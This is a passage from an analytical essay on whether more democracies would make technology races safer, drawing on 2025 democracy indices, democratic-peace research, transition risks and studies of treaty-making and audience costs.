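The headline findings for 2025 appear contradictory. Freedom House reported a 20th consecutive year of decline, and V-Dem reported a further decline. The EIU, however, reported that democracy had stabilised after eight years of falling scores and suggested that the "democracy recession" was ending.

The world average in the EIU's democracy index was the lowest in the index's history in 2024 (The Independent, *Only 25 countries in the world are fully functioning democracies*). It then rose from 5.17 to 5.19 (BusinessWorld, *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking*, 2026), and the number of full and flawed democracies rose from 77 to 80 (Democracy Without Borders, *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*).

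Most of the contradiction disappears on a common scale, because both indices show almost no change in the average country. V-Dem's country average for the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.002, from 0.374 to 0.372. The EIU's rise of 0.02 on a ten-point scale is equal to a rise of 0.002 on V-Dem's. V-Dem's principal investigators add that scores for 175 of 179 countries did not change by a statistically significant amount during the year.

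A couple of countries can produce changes of this size. A rise of 0.02 across 167 countries amounts to about 3.3 points in total, subject to rounding. Gabon gained 1.31 points and Bolivia 1.12, together nearly three-quarters of that total. Bolivia held a free election that ended almost 20 years of rule by one party. Gabon returned to civilian government after a coup, but V-Dem still classes it as an electoral autocracy. In V-Dem's data, the United States' drop of 0.18 alone lowers the country average by 0.001, half of the recorded fall.

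Freedom House bases its headline on how many countries moved in each direction. In 2025, 54 countries lost points and 35 gained them. A country that loses one point counts as much as one that loses eight, so in a year of many small losses and a few large gains, Freedom House would report a decline and the EIU an improvement. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation with its own index, uses an even more sensitive test. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025) reports that over half of all countries declined in at least one aspect of democracy over five years. When an index covers many aspects, a country can easily decline in one while improving in several others.

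Some differences between the EIU and V-Dem reflect real disagreement about countries. The EIU added Romania, Malawi, Senegal and Paraguay to its list of democracies and removed Moldova. V-Dem already counted all five countries as democracies, and it lists Romania and Senegal among the countries moving toward autocracy. The EIU raised Romania's score because of strong turnout at its recent elections. V-Dem is concerned about intimidation of the opposition, attacks on the media and a presidential election that the constitutional court annulled in 2024. Argentina's EIU score rose by 0.38, one of the five largest gains of the year, while V-Dem has recorded a decline there since Javier Milei became president.

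A single year is a poor test of a trend. Over the decade to 2025, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell significantly in 48 countries, rose significantly in 15, and showed no clear change in the remaining 116 or so. Significant declines were about three times as common as significant gains, but they occurred in only about a quarter of countries, which is far from a general collapse.

### Whether the decline is real

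All of these figures depend on somebody's opinion. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) examined indicators that require much less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, their share of the vote, and whether leaders get around term limits. If rulers everywhere were skewing elections in their own favour, they should be losing less often. Little and Meng found little evidence of global democratic decline in these indicators over the previous decade.

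Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap between objective indicators and expert ratings. Experts may have become harsher, perhaps because everyone around them was talking about the decline of democracy. Or leaders may have turned to subtler methods of undermining democracy that objective indicators do not capture. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but they argued that the existing evidence did not establish it.

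V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert who is always stricter than the others. But if all the experts become stricter in the same years, the scores will fall just as they would in a real decline.

Knutsen and colleagues (2024), a group of V-Dem researchers, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the objective indicators cover too little of what democracy means. They were also not persuaded that growing bias among experts explains the trend. Poland and Brazil show why coverage matters. V-Dem recorded several years of attacks on the media and the courts in both countries before their governments lost elections, Brazil's in 2022 and Poland's in 2023. An index of incumbent defeats would count both as healthy democracies and would not capture the earlier attacks.

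If pessimism drives the ratings, then among experts who rate the same country in the same year, the more pessimistic ones should give lower scores. Finding no such difference would be evidence against the bias theory but would not disprove it, because comparing experts with each other cannot reveal pessimism that they all share equally.

V-Dem's scores offer some further evidence against general gloom among experts as the explanation for the decline, because gloom ought to lower the scores for most countries and most questions together. Experts raised their scores substantially for The Gambia, Sri Lanka and Seychelles, and their scores for different aspects of democracy moved differently. A 2026 commentary by the four principal investigators, including Knutsen, reports the parts of the electoral index separately. Among countries that still hold elections, the average quality of those elections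 has stayed flat over the last decade. The fall began with freedom of expression and freedom of association.

Little and Meng found that elections still remove incumbents about as well as they used to, and V-Dem's experts report much the same when asked directly about elections. The two sides are therefore closer than their argument suggests. They still disagree about whether free expression and association have declined, which is hard to observe without asking someone's opinion. The experts could be right that they have, or they could be reacting to a few notorious cases.

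Another part of the decline takes hardly any judgement to measure, because coups are easy to observe. The principal investigators describe a more recent fall in the extent to which elected officials govern at all, mostly because of armed takeovers in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. The EIU counts eight successful removals of civilian governments in Africa within five years. These takeovers fit poorly with the usual account of elected leaders slowly dismantling the system from inside, and these states are unlikely to be leading any technology race.

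Neither side of the dispute supports premise 1, the forecast that the world is becoming more democratic. According to V-Dem, democracy has been declining since the early 2010s, while according to Little and Meng it has stayed at about the same level.

### How fast regimes change

V-Dem tracks movement toward or away from democracy in episodes. An episode starts when a country's electoral index changes by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts once the changes add up to more than 0.1. A country that loses 0.02 a year would take more than five years to appear on the list, and V-Dem would then backdate the start. The 0.1 threshold reduces false alarms, but it also means that counts for recent years tend to rise later, as V-Dem adds slower episodes.

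At the end of 2025, 18 countries were democratizing and 44 were autocratizing. The democratizing countries have 5 percent of the world's people, over half of them in Brazil, and the autocratizing countries have 41 percent. In 1992, after the Cold War ended, 73 countries were democratizing. That number had dropped to 18 by 2012 and has stayed near that level since.

The number of autocratizing countries reached a record 50 in 2021 and may have peaked then. Nord and colleagues are wary of that interpretation because some countries, including Russia and Türkiye, left the list when they became stable autocracies.

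Ten of the 18 democratizing countries, including Brazil and Poland, are recovering from a recent decline. The other eight have a combined population of about 40 million, or half a percent of the world's population. China and Russia are not among the 18, and score 0.04 and 0.06 respectively on the Liberal Democracy Index.

Movement in either direction usually takes years, as these cases from V-Dem's data illustrate.

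| Country | Change | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | Autocracy to democracy | 2013 to 2023 | 10 |
| Seychelles | Electoral autocracy to liberal democracy | 2012 to 2020 | 8 |
| Mauritius | Electoral autocracy back to democracy | 2023 to 2025 | 2 |
| Serbia | Liberal democracy to electoral autocracy | 2010 to 2014 | 4 |
| Hungary | Liberal democracy to electoral autocracy | 2010 to 2018 | 8 |
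| India | Democracy to electoral autocracy | 2009 to 2017 | 8 |

Mauritius recovered quickly because it had decades of democratic practice to return to. The American decline was also unusually fast, though a coup is faster. Viktor Orbán took over four years to bring about a decline of the same size in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić took eight years in Serbia, and Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Türkiye each took about a decade.

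Not every episode of democratization or autocratization changes a country's regime type. Of the ten current democratizers that began as autocracies, seven had become democracies by 2025. That 70 percent success rate is encouraging, but it is based on only ten countries, most of them small. Zambia, one of the ten recovering countries, restored democracy in 2022 but no longer qualified as a democracy in 2025. Among the 44 autocratizers, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of those had already ceased to be democracies. About 70 percent of the declines in the current wave have eventually reversed, often through an election held early in the process.

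Countries near the bottom of the EIU's democracy index have moved down more often than up. Since the index began in 2006, seven countries first rated authoritarian have become hybrid regimes, while thirteen hybrid regimes have become authoritarian. Only five countries have made a lasting move from hybrid regime to flawed democracy, and one of them, Thailand, went through a coup and five years of turmoil in the process.

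From 1975 to 2016, the number of democracies grew by 59, or about 1.4 a year. If that pace resumed and no democracy broke down, the remaining 92 autocracies would take about 64 years to become democracies. If real mixed pairs behave like those in the earlier three-country example, a world that is two-thirds democratic could still be more dangerous than one with no democracies.

Change can also come in bursts, as it did around 1990, and one transition in a leading state would matter more than dozens elsewhere. These are the best arguments for "could become". But such bursts are hard to plan for, because the one around 1990 followed the collapse of a superpower, which few people had predicted. A transition could also take longer than the development of advanced AI. Even the slower of Gan's two simulated paths to advanced AI took less than six years, whereas Fiji needed ten to become a democracy.

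## Peace between democracies, and what a partial shift does

Democracies very rarely go to war with each other, although they often go to war with autocracies. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace, and premise 2 of the hopeful argument draws on it. *Peace and Democracy* (Gleditsch, 2008) reports few if any clear wars between democracies since 1815, unless democracy or war is defined too loosely.

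A conflict usually counts as a war if it kills more than 1,000 people in battle in a year, and the peace between democracies seems to hold even with a threshold of 25 deaths. Gleditsch discusses three possible exceptions. Spain had an elected parliament when it fought the United States in 1898, but its monarch kept considerable power and American leaders did not see Spain as a democracy. Germany had an elected parliament in 1914, but the emperor had special powers over foreign and defence policy. Britain declared war on Finland during the Second World War under pressure from Stalin, but the two countries never fought.

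The Kargil War of 1999 is harder to dismiss as a counterexample. The elected governments of India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Polity, a widely used dataset on regimes, classed Pakistan as a full democracy at the time (Mansfield and Snyder, 2002, *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*). In Spain, Germany and Pakistan, a monarch or an army held much of the power to decide on war. If these cases are excluded for that reason, the democratic peace covers only states whose elected leaders control the military, a smaller group than all states with elections.

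Counts of wars also leave out much hostility. Chan (2009) points out in *The democratic peace proposition* that the standard data on wars between states exclude Britain's and France's colonial wars because their opponents did not count as states. When a large country overwhelms a very small one, as the United States did in Grenada, the fighting ends before 1,000 people have died, so it is not counted as a war. During the Cold War, the United States also repeatedly tried to undermine radical governments in Latin America. Defenders of the democratic peace reply that the targets were not fully democratic. Since technology races fall short of war, evidence about war can't settle how democracies would behave in a technology race.

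The claim that democracies are more peaceful in general has weaker support than the claim that they are peaceful toward each other. Most studies find that democracies have taken part in wars about as often as other states since the Napoleonic Wars. But they may start fewer crises. *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* (Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues, 2017) uses data for 1951 to 2006, where each observation is one state facing one possible target for one year. Democracies started a crisis in about 3 of every 10,000 observations and autocracies in about 5. Among the regimes in between, the more closed ones started a crisis in about 3 and the more open ones in about 5. Gleditsch sees no such advantage for democracies in who starts wars, though that is notoriously hard to measure.

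### How hard the pattern is to explain away

Democracies tend to be rich, to trade a lot and to belong to the same alliances, and any of these could be the real cause of the peace between them. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that such a confounder would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of countries to explain away the association between democracy and peace. By this measure, the association is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

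This invented example uses a confounder that causes conflict instead of preventing it. Suppose border disputes cause all conflict, regime type has no effect, and democratic pairs fight one forty-seventh as often as other pairs. Border disputes must then be 47 times rarer among democratic pairs, affecting, for example, 0.2% of them and 9.4% of other pairs. If border disputes caused only part of the conflict, the difference would have to be even larger. Imai and Lo conclude that critics would need a far more powerful confounder than any they have proposed.

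This makes it unlikely that a single overlooked factor created the whole pattern. But several factors together can act as one confounder, and the combination of wealth, alliance, trade and no border disputes may be much more strongly linked to democracy in both countries than any one of these traits is. Causation could also run from peace to democracy. Chan gives Scandinavia as an example of a peaceful region where democratic institutions could develop more easily. A strong association can also rest on few independent tests. France and Belgium add a new peaceful observation every year, and Chan asks how much of the pattern comes from counting the same peaceful pairs repeatedly.

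Trade and finance are the leading alternative explanation. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that rich countries have less to gain from seizing land, and that countries with open capital markets can show resolve without fighting. When investors are free to move their money, a government that makes threats visibly loses capital, so its rival has reason to take the threats seriously. When Gartzke included economic development, open markets and shared interests in a statistical model of conflict, the effect of democracy disappeared.

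Allan Dafoe re-examined that result in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011). The disappearance depended on a sample that left out years before 1966 and some communist countries, on controls for region, and on a mistake in how the model handled time. Dafoe concluded that the democratic peace survived. Trade and finance may contribute to peace alongside democracy, as Gleditsch allows. If they account for most of the peace, a country that became democratic but stayed poor and economically closed would add little to it.

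Shared interests are the other main rival explanation. Most democracies of the Cold War were allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, which gave them a reason to get along regardless of their regimes. Gleditsch replies that democratic pairs were also peaceful before the Cold War and have stayed peaceful since it ended. A related objection is that democracies stick together only while they are few and surrounded by autocracies, so their peace should weaken as they multiply. After correcting the data and tests, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett found in *The Democratic Peace* that democratic pairs instead became more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816.

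Statistical models can't cleanly separate the effect of alliances from the effect of democracy, because democracies often choose each other as allies. A model that holds alliances constant may therefore remove part of democracy's effect. Case studies have not resolved the question either. Christopher Layne examined four crises from 1861 to 1923 involving the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and concluded that ordinary power politics had prevented war. Other scholars have studied the same crises and disagreed.

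The association between shared democracy and peace is about as well established as any in the study of war, and democracy probably causes some of it. But Gleditsch notes that distance, wealth and alliances account for more of the variation in war than shared democracy does, partly because pairs of democracies were rare for most of the past two centuries.

### Whether democracies fear each other less

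Of the proposed mechanisms, perceived threat matters most for a technology race because it is close to enmity in the race models. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested it in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), using national samples of 762 British and 1,273 American adults. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. Tomz and Weeks randomly varied whether the description called the country a democracy. The description also specified other things that people might guess from the regime, such as whether the country was an ally. Respondents then said whether they would support a military strike on the country's nuclear sites.

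| Sample | Support if not a democracy | Support if a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

Because regime type varied at random, trade links or past alliances cannot explain these differences. Further questions suggested that the differences arose mainly because respondents considered a nuclear-armed democracy less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking one. They did not expect a strike on a democracy to cost more or to be more likely to fail.

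The scenario resembles a technology race, since the rival is about to acquire a dangerous technology. The results support the idea that shared democracy reduces fear, though the effect is moderate. Among Americans, support for a strike fell by about a fifth when the rival was a democracy, but 42% still supported one. The respondents were also members of the public reacting to a short description, while officials and executives with their own sources of information decide how fast a laboratory works.

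There is less evidence about public attitudes in autocracies. Goldsmith and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chinese citizens were also significantly less likely to favour attacking a democratic opponent. This finding is relevant to races in which an autocracy trails a democracy, where safety depends on the autocracy's fear of losing. However, Goldsmith and colleagues doubt that such attitudes restrain a leader unless an organised opposition can use them.

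On this account, a leader who faces strong political competition avoids attacking a democracy because rivals could easily argue that the attack was wrong, that negotiation would have worked, and that a democracy is hard to beat. Peru's conflicts with Ecuador fit the theory. Peru never started one when its political competition was strong and Ecuador was democratic, but it started three after 1941 when competition in Peru was weaker.

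This mechanism may work less well in technology races. A research programme can stay secret for years and, unlike an invasion, has no obvious public moment for the opposition to object to. Electoral competition can also push a government to go faster. John F. Kennedy, for example, campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

### Whether less war means less arming

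If democracies expect fewer wars, they might spend less on preparing for them. Benjamin Fordham and Thomas Walker found in *Kantian Liberalism, Regime Type, and Military Resource Allocation* (2005) that democracies devote a smaller share of their resources to the military than autocracies. The pattern seems to reverse during wars, when democracies spend more, according to evidence cited by Goldsmith and colleagues.

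An average across many countries is a weak guide to the few that lead in technology. The United States has outspent every other country on its military for decades while remaining a democracy. Two democracies that trust each other may still arm heavily against a third state, and an accident in their laboratories would be as dangerous as if they had been racing each other.

Military budgets are also a poor measure of how much a country is rushing to develop new technology. Much of the money goes to salaries, fuel and bases, while a new technology can come from a small programme or from a company outside the defence budget, so a country could halve its army while speeding up its most dangerous research.

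Democracies may have a particular reason to want advanced weapons. They lose fewer soldiers in war than autocracies do, and Gleditsch thinks this is plausibly because they have better technology and can strike from further away. Emery-Xu and colleagues took democracies' efforts to limit casualties as a reason to expect them to be more careful in a race. But a government that wants to protect its soldiers may also be more eager for weapons that keep them out of danger, so concern about casualties could make a race either safer or more dangerous.

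### From pairs to the whole world

As the earlier three-country example showed, even if democracies rarely fight each other, it does not follow that a world with more democracies has less war. Ray (1998), in *Does Democracy Cause Peace*, warns that research on democracy and war has often overlooked this problem.

In *Peace and Democracy*, Gleditsch and Hegre (1997) combined the two main findings, that democracies almost never fight each other and that they fight about as often as other states. Nearly all of democracies' wars must therefore be with autocracies, which means that mixed pairs are more war-prone than autocratic pairs. When democracies are rare, each new one creates many mixed pairs and few democratic ones, so war should increase at first as democracy spreads and decline only after democracies become common enough.

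Invented conflict rates show how this works. Suppose the rate is 1 for autocratic pairs, 2 for mixed pairs and 0.2 for democratic pairs. If *p* is the share of states that are democracies, and the number of states is large, then *p*² of all pairs are democratic, 2*p*(1 − *p*) are mixed and (1 − *p*)² are autocratic. Total risk is

0.2*p*² + 2 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 2*p* − 2.8*p*².

Suppose instead that autocratic pairs are the most dangerous, with a rate of 2, and that mixed pairs have a rate of 1. Total risk is then 2 − 2*p* + 0.2*p*², which falls continuously as *p* rises from 0 to 1.

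| Share of democracies | Risk if mixed pairs are most dangerous | Risk if autocratic pairs are most dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| 36% | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| 49% | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| 71% | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the first set of rates, risk peaks when about 36% of states are democracies and returns to its starting level only at about 71%. These thresholds depend heavily on how high the rate is for mixed pairs. If it is 1.2 instead of 2, risk peaks at 17% and returns to its starting level at 33%.

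The peak is also the point where democracies and autocracies face equal risk. With the first set of rates, a democracy's average risk is 0.2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and an autocracy's is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and the two are equal when about 36% of states are democracies. A state that changes from autocracy to democracy takes on a democracy's average risk instead of an autocracy's, so the change raises total risk if the democracy's average is higher and reduces it if the democracy's average is lower.

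This lets us roughly locate the real world on the curve without knowing the conflict rates. If democracies fight exactly as often as autocracies, the world is at the peak, and a few more democracies would change little. Gleditsch reports that democracies were somewhat less involved in war during and after the Cold War, which would place the world in recent decades beyond the peak.

By V-Dem's count, 49% of states were democracies in 2025. That is past the share at which risk peaks in the first example too, although total risk there is still 1.31 times that of a world of autocracies. The fall from 95 democracies to 87 since 2016 would have raised that ratio from 1.27 to 1.31. So even someone who accepts that mixed pairs are the most dangerous has reason to regret the recent decline. The comparison with a world without democracies matters less, because nobody is choosing between the two.

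Regions can be at different points on the curve, which matters because most wars are between neighbours. Gleditsch suggests that further democratization would probably reduce war in Europe but might provoke it in the Middle East, where democracies are few. In a technology race, the relevant group is the competitors, who may be in different regions. With only two competitors and the first set of rates, risk starts at 1 if both are autocracies, doubles when one becomes a democracy, and drops to 0.2 when the other follows. If the two leaders are already a mixed pair, new democracies elsewhere do not change the risk between them. At the same rates, that risk would halve if the democracy in the pair collapsed.

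The calculation treats the three rates as fixed, but they probably are not. In *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, Gates and Hegre (1999) argue that democratic norms spread through international relations as democracies multiply, which would make the later part of the decline steeper. Gleditsch adds that an autocracy would find it harder to attack a democratic neighbour without punishment if most of the world were democratic. Gates and Hegre also argue that war increases the share of democracies, because democracies tend to win their wars.

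Gleditsch compared the share of democracies with the share of countries at war from 1816 to 2002 and found tentative support for the idea that, as the share of democracies grows, war first becomes more common and then less common. However, the evidence comes from only one world history, and two world wars dominate it.

### Whether mixed pairs are the most dangerous

Much of the case against a partial shift depends on mixed pairs being more dangerous than autocratic ones. The evidence comes mainly from counting wars, and the way researchers count them may exaggerate this danger. Chan notes that many datasets break a large war into separate conflicts between each pair of opponents. In the Korean War, North Korea attacked the South, and a coalition that included many democracies then joined the fighting. Each democracy adds another mixed pair to the data, even the Netherlands, which suffered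 about 100 casualties. Most of these democracies would not have fought without the United States.

Counting deaths suggests a different ranking. Gleditsch lists the six deadliest wars between states since 1815: both world wars, the wars in Korea and Vietnam, Japan's war with China, and Iraq's with Iran. Each killed more than half a million people in battle, and all six began between non-democracies. Democracies later joined several and sometimes escalated them. If the aim is to prevent the worst disasters, it may be right to assign autocratic pairs the highest rate, and the table's second column of risks would be the better guide.

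Citizens' attitudes also provide some evidence against the idea that mixed pairs are the most hostile. If Chinese citizens are less willing to attack democracies than autocracies, then they, at least, are less hostile in a mixed pair than in an autocratic one. Rulers may feel differently. A successful democracy next door shows an autocrat's subjects that they could live under another system, and Gleditsch suggests that this might provoke attacks.

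Dividing states into two regime types may also hide part of the pattern. Ratner's *Checking In On Democratic Peace* describes a study by David Altman, Federico Rojas-de-Galarreta and Francisco Urdinez of about 33,000 yearly observations of neighbouring states. They found less conflict where a pair's overall level of democracy was higher and where the gap between the two states was smaller. If two neighbours both score 0.1 on a democracy index and one rises to 0.5, their average rises to 0.3, but the gap between them grows from zero to 0.4. Whether conflict becomes more likely depends on which change has the larger effect.

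### The danger of a half-finished transition

All these comparisons concern countries with settled regimes. Mansfield and Snyder argue that the transition to democracy is itself dangerous. When an autocracy begins to open up, many people enter politics before parties, courts and independent media are strong enough to handle the competition. Leaders who need mass support but want to avoid full accountability turn to nationalism and exaggerate foreign threats. Rivals then accuse them of being too soft, and the leaders can find it hard to back down from what they have said.

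Chile's war against Peru and Bolivia in 1879 is one of their examples. Five years earlier, Chile had given the vote to all men with property. When Bolivia raised taxes on Chilean nitrate companies, President Aníbal Pinto wanted to avoid a war. But opposition parties facing an election called his foreign policy cowardly, mining interests planted pro-war stories in the press, and Pinto declared war.

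To test the theory, Mansfield and Snyder examined all recognised states from 1816 to 1992. They used Polity's scale from −10 to 10, on which scores above 6 indicate a full democracy, scores below −6 a full autocracy, and scores in between a mixed regime. They defined an incomplete transition as a move from autocracy to a mixed regime over five years, and checked whether the country entered a war in the following year. A separate scale from 0 to 10 measured how concentrated and well regulated central authority was. They also accounted for civil wars, whether the country was a major power, and how power was distributed among the major powers.

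Incomplete transitions to democracy increased the risk of war, especially where central authority was weaker. There were only scattered signs that transitions to full democracy raised the risk, and very little sign that moves towards autocracy did. The democratizing countries also tended to start their wars, so the added risk did not come only from weak states being attacked.

Narang and Nelson dispute the central result in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009). They report that very few countries in the data combined an incomplete transition, weak institutions and a war. The statistical relationship between incomplete democratization and war also depends entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. If one empire's collapse produced the pattern, several wars in the data may be little more than one event, and there is not much reason to expect the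 same result elsewhere.

Gleditsch cites work by Michael Ward and Kristian Gleditsch suggesting that moves away from democracy are probably at least as dangerous as moves towards it. If so, the danger comes from instability, and the 44 countries that V-Dem now lists as autocratizing would be a larger worry than the 18 democratizing ones.

The general warning about half-finished transitions therefore rests more on plausible cases than on firm statistics. Some of those cases are still worth taking seriously for technology races, because the pressures Mansfield and Snyder describe can produce an arms build-up as well as a war. In Germany before 1914, industrialists wanted a larger fleet and landowners wanted high tariffs on food, so each group supported the other's demand. The Navy League, a nationalist pressure group, then attacked the government for being too weak against Germany's enemies.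 Germany had elections and mass politics, but its ministers answered to the emperor, and voters could not remove them.

Divided authority also made it hard for other governments to know whose word to trust. In July 1914, even the chief of staff of Germany's ally Austria wondered whether the chancellor or the head of the army was in charge in Berlin. A country with such divided authority would struggle to convince a rival that it had slowed a dangerous programme, even if part of its government sincerely wanted to.

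## Whether democracies make and keep more agreements

Besides its claim about avoiding war, premise 2 holds that democracies cooperate more. In a technology race, that would mean agreeing to go slowly and then doing so. Signing more agreements doesn't show that a government is more likely to keep them, since it may sign many because it takes them lightly, or few because it intends to keep every one.

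Political scientists have proposed several ways in which democracy could matter:

- Voters can use agreements as information about their leaders, because a foreign partner will complain if a leader cheats. Leaders who depend on voters should then sign more agreements.
- Leaders who break a public threat or promise pay a domestic political price, called an audience cost. If democratic leaders pay a higher price, other governments should believe them more readily.
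- A free press and independent courts help partners check compliance. Partners should be more willing to sign with a democracy and should catch its violations sooner.
- Many democracies need their legislature's consent to a treaty. Their leaders should drive harder bargains, fail to reach some agreements, and keep more of those they reach.
- Democracies change leaders often. New leaders might drop their predecessors' promises, or the threat of removal might keep leaders honest.

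Nearly all the evidence comes from trade and military alliances, where there are enough cases to count.

### Agreements as information for voters

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) gives the most developed account of the first mechanism. It models a conflict over tariffs between leaders, who want them high because they profit from protecting industries, and voters, who want them lower. The leader sets a tariff, the world price then changes by chance, and voters see only the final price. They can't tell whether a price of $121 comes from a world price of $110 and a 10% tariff or a world price of $100 and a 21% tariff.

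Because voters can't separate bad luck from a greedy leader, they re-elect the leader if they are well enough off and vote for removal if they are not. A leader who kept tariffs moderate can therefore lose office over a price shock abroad. Let *v* be the chance that voters back such a leader, and let *r* measure how far elections decide who governs, from 0 in a pure autocracy to 1 in a pure democracy. The leader's chance of staying in office is

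*r* × *v* + (1 − *r*).

A trade agreement sets a lower tariff. If the leader exceeds it, the partner country or a body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) complains in public. Few voters read tariff schedules, but they may well hear that a foreign government has accused theirs of cheating. They can then re-elect any leader who has drawn no complaint, instead of judging by prices. A leader who complies is sure to stay in office, so the agreement raises the chance of staying by *r* × (1 − *v*).

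Suppose, using invented numbers, that *v* is 0.7, each term in office is worth 1 to the leader, and leaders value each term at 90% of the one before. For simplicity, assume the agreement leaves the tariff unchanged.

| Weight of elections (*r*) | Chance of staying without agreement | Value of office without agreement | Value with agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
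| 0.2 | 94% | 6.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 4.3 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 70% | 2.7 | 10 | 7.3 |

In this model, a leader gains more from a trade agreement when elections matter more. If the agreement also lowers the tariff, the leader gives up some profit, so only leaders who are democratic and patient enough benefit overall. Democratic leaders are as greedy as autocrats and don't necessarily set lower tariffs without an agreement. They sign more agreements because they have more to fear from voters' mistakes.

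Mansfield and colleagues tested the prediction on trade agreements from 1951 to 1992, using almost 224,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries. They took account of alliances, distance, existing trade, colonial ties and the size of each economy, among other things. For countries at the two ends of the Polity scale, they estimated these chances of a typical pair forming an agreement in a given year:

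| Pair | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy, one autocracy | 0.28% |
| Two autocracies | 0.13% |

Democratic pairs were about twice as likely as mixed pairs to form an agreement, and about four times as likely as autocratic pairs. With a different measure of democracy, democratic pairs were about three times as likely as autocratic ones. The result also held when Mansfield and colleagues accounted for planned economies, which were all autocratic and rarely joined such agreements. A smaller change in regime, such as a five-point rise in one country's score on the 21-point scale, increases the odds of an agreement by about 20%.

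If these estimates carried over to technology races, they would remove much of the worry about a partial shift to democracy. Each additional democracy among three countries raises the sum of the yearly chances for the three pairs, from 0.39% with no democracies to 0.69% with one, 1.13% with two and 1.71% with three. But the method partly builds in this pattern. The equation adds the effects of the two countries' scores and has no term for their combination, so if democracy helps at all, mixed pairs must fall between pairs of autocracies and pairs of democracies. Any special difficulty between democracies and autocracies would not show up in the estimates.

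The test also does not establish the mechanism. Mansfield and colleagues observed which countries signed, but not what voters knew or whether leaders kept their word. Democracies might sign more trade agreements simply because exporters can lobby more freely there.

### What decision makers want

In *Political Regimes and International Trade*, Dai (2002) objected to an earlier model, published in 2000 by Mansfield and two colleagues, in which legislatures rather than voters constrain democratic leaders. A democratic leader in the model needs the consent of a legislature that wants more protection than the leader does, while an autocrat needs nobody's consent. One country makes an offer that the other can take or leave. Mansfield and colleagues had concluded that two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do, whatever the people involved want.

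Dai found that some of the offers in their solution were not the best available to the leader making them. Once Dai corrected the offers, whether two democracies settled on lower barriers than a democracy and an autocracy depended on preferences. Suppose that democratic leaders want a barrier of 10 and their legislatures want 13. By Dai's formulas, two democracies settle on barriers that total 10.6. When an autocrat makes the offer to a democracy, the total is 10.1 if the autocrat wants a barrier of 5 and 12.3 if the autocrat wants 12.

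Dai did not challenge the statistical test, and the objection does not apply directly to the 2002 voter model. But that model also depends on preferences, since it assumes that leaders want higher tariffs than voters do. Mansfield and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the reverse case. The equivalent assumption for a technology race is that leaders want to go faster than voters do. If voters are keener to win than their government is, the leader would not lose votes after a public alarm about cheating.

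In Dai's numerical example, two democratic leaders who could ignore their legislatures would agree on a total of 10, so the need for legislative consent makes their agreement slightly less ambitious. But a leader whose legislature would reject a weak deal can refuse to concede too much, and democracies in the model generally get better terms from autocracies than autocracies get from them. In a technology race, a democratic government might likewise get its rival to accept more restraint. But its legislature could also block a deal that would have made both countries safer, if it were more hostile to the rival than the leader was.

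### Audience costs and their critics

James Fearon set out the argument about audience costs in 1994. Governments in a dispute have reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight, so a rival may ignore what they say. A public threat is more believable if the leader would lose support by backing down, which is the audience cost. Suppose that war would leave a leader 20 points worse off than giving way, so the leader would normally give way. If giving way after a public threat also meant losing support worth 30 points, the leader would prefer to fight, and the rival would have reason to believe the threat. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders can generally create higher audience costs, which would make their threats more credible.

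The same reasoning applies to promises. If a leader would gain 20 units from secretly restarting a dangerous programme and lose 30 in a public scandal, a promise to stop is credible only when the chance of exposure is above two in three. The chance matters because the leader suffers the loss only if someone finds out.

Jessica Weeks argued that the audience that punishes a leader for backing down from a threat doesn't have to consist of voters. Its members must be able to act together against the leader and must disapprove of the broken threat, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. Senior officials in an autocracy can meet these conditions. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, the secret police, and nearly all of these officials kept their posts. In a personalist regime, one leader controls the security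 services and appointments, so officials who plot against the leader take a great risk and may lose their careers even if they succeed.

Weeks tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by checking whether the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. Targets should resist less often if they believe a threat.

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resists |
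|---|---|
| Democracy | 27% |
| Single-party autocracy | 27% |
| Military autocracy | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist autocracy | 48% |

Democracies appeared to do better than autocracies largely because all autocracies were put in one group. Single-party regimes did as well as democracies, and the gap between democracies and military regimes was within the margin of error. Personalist regimes did clearly worse. New democracies also did poorly, though that estimate is less certain. Weeks argues that this is because outsiders cannot yet tell whether the new rules bind the leader. If so, a wave of democratization would at first produce governments that are believed less than an established party dictatorship.

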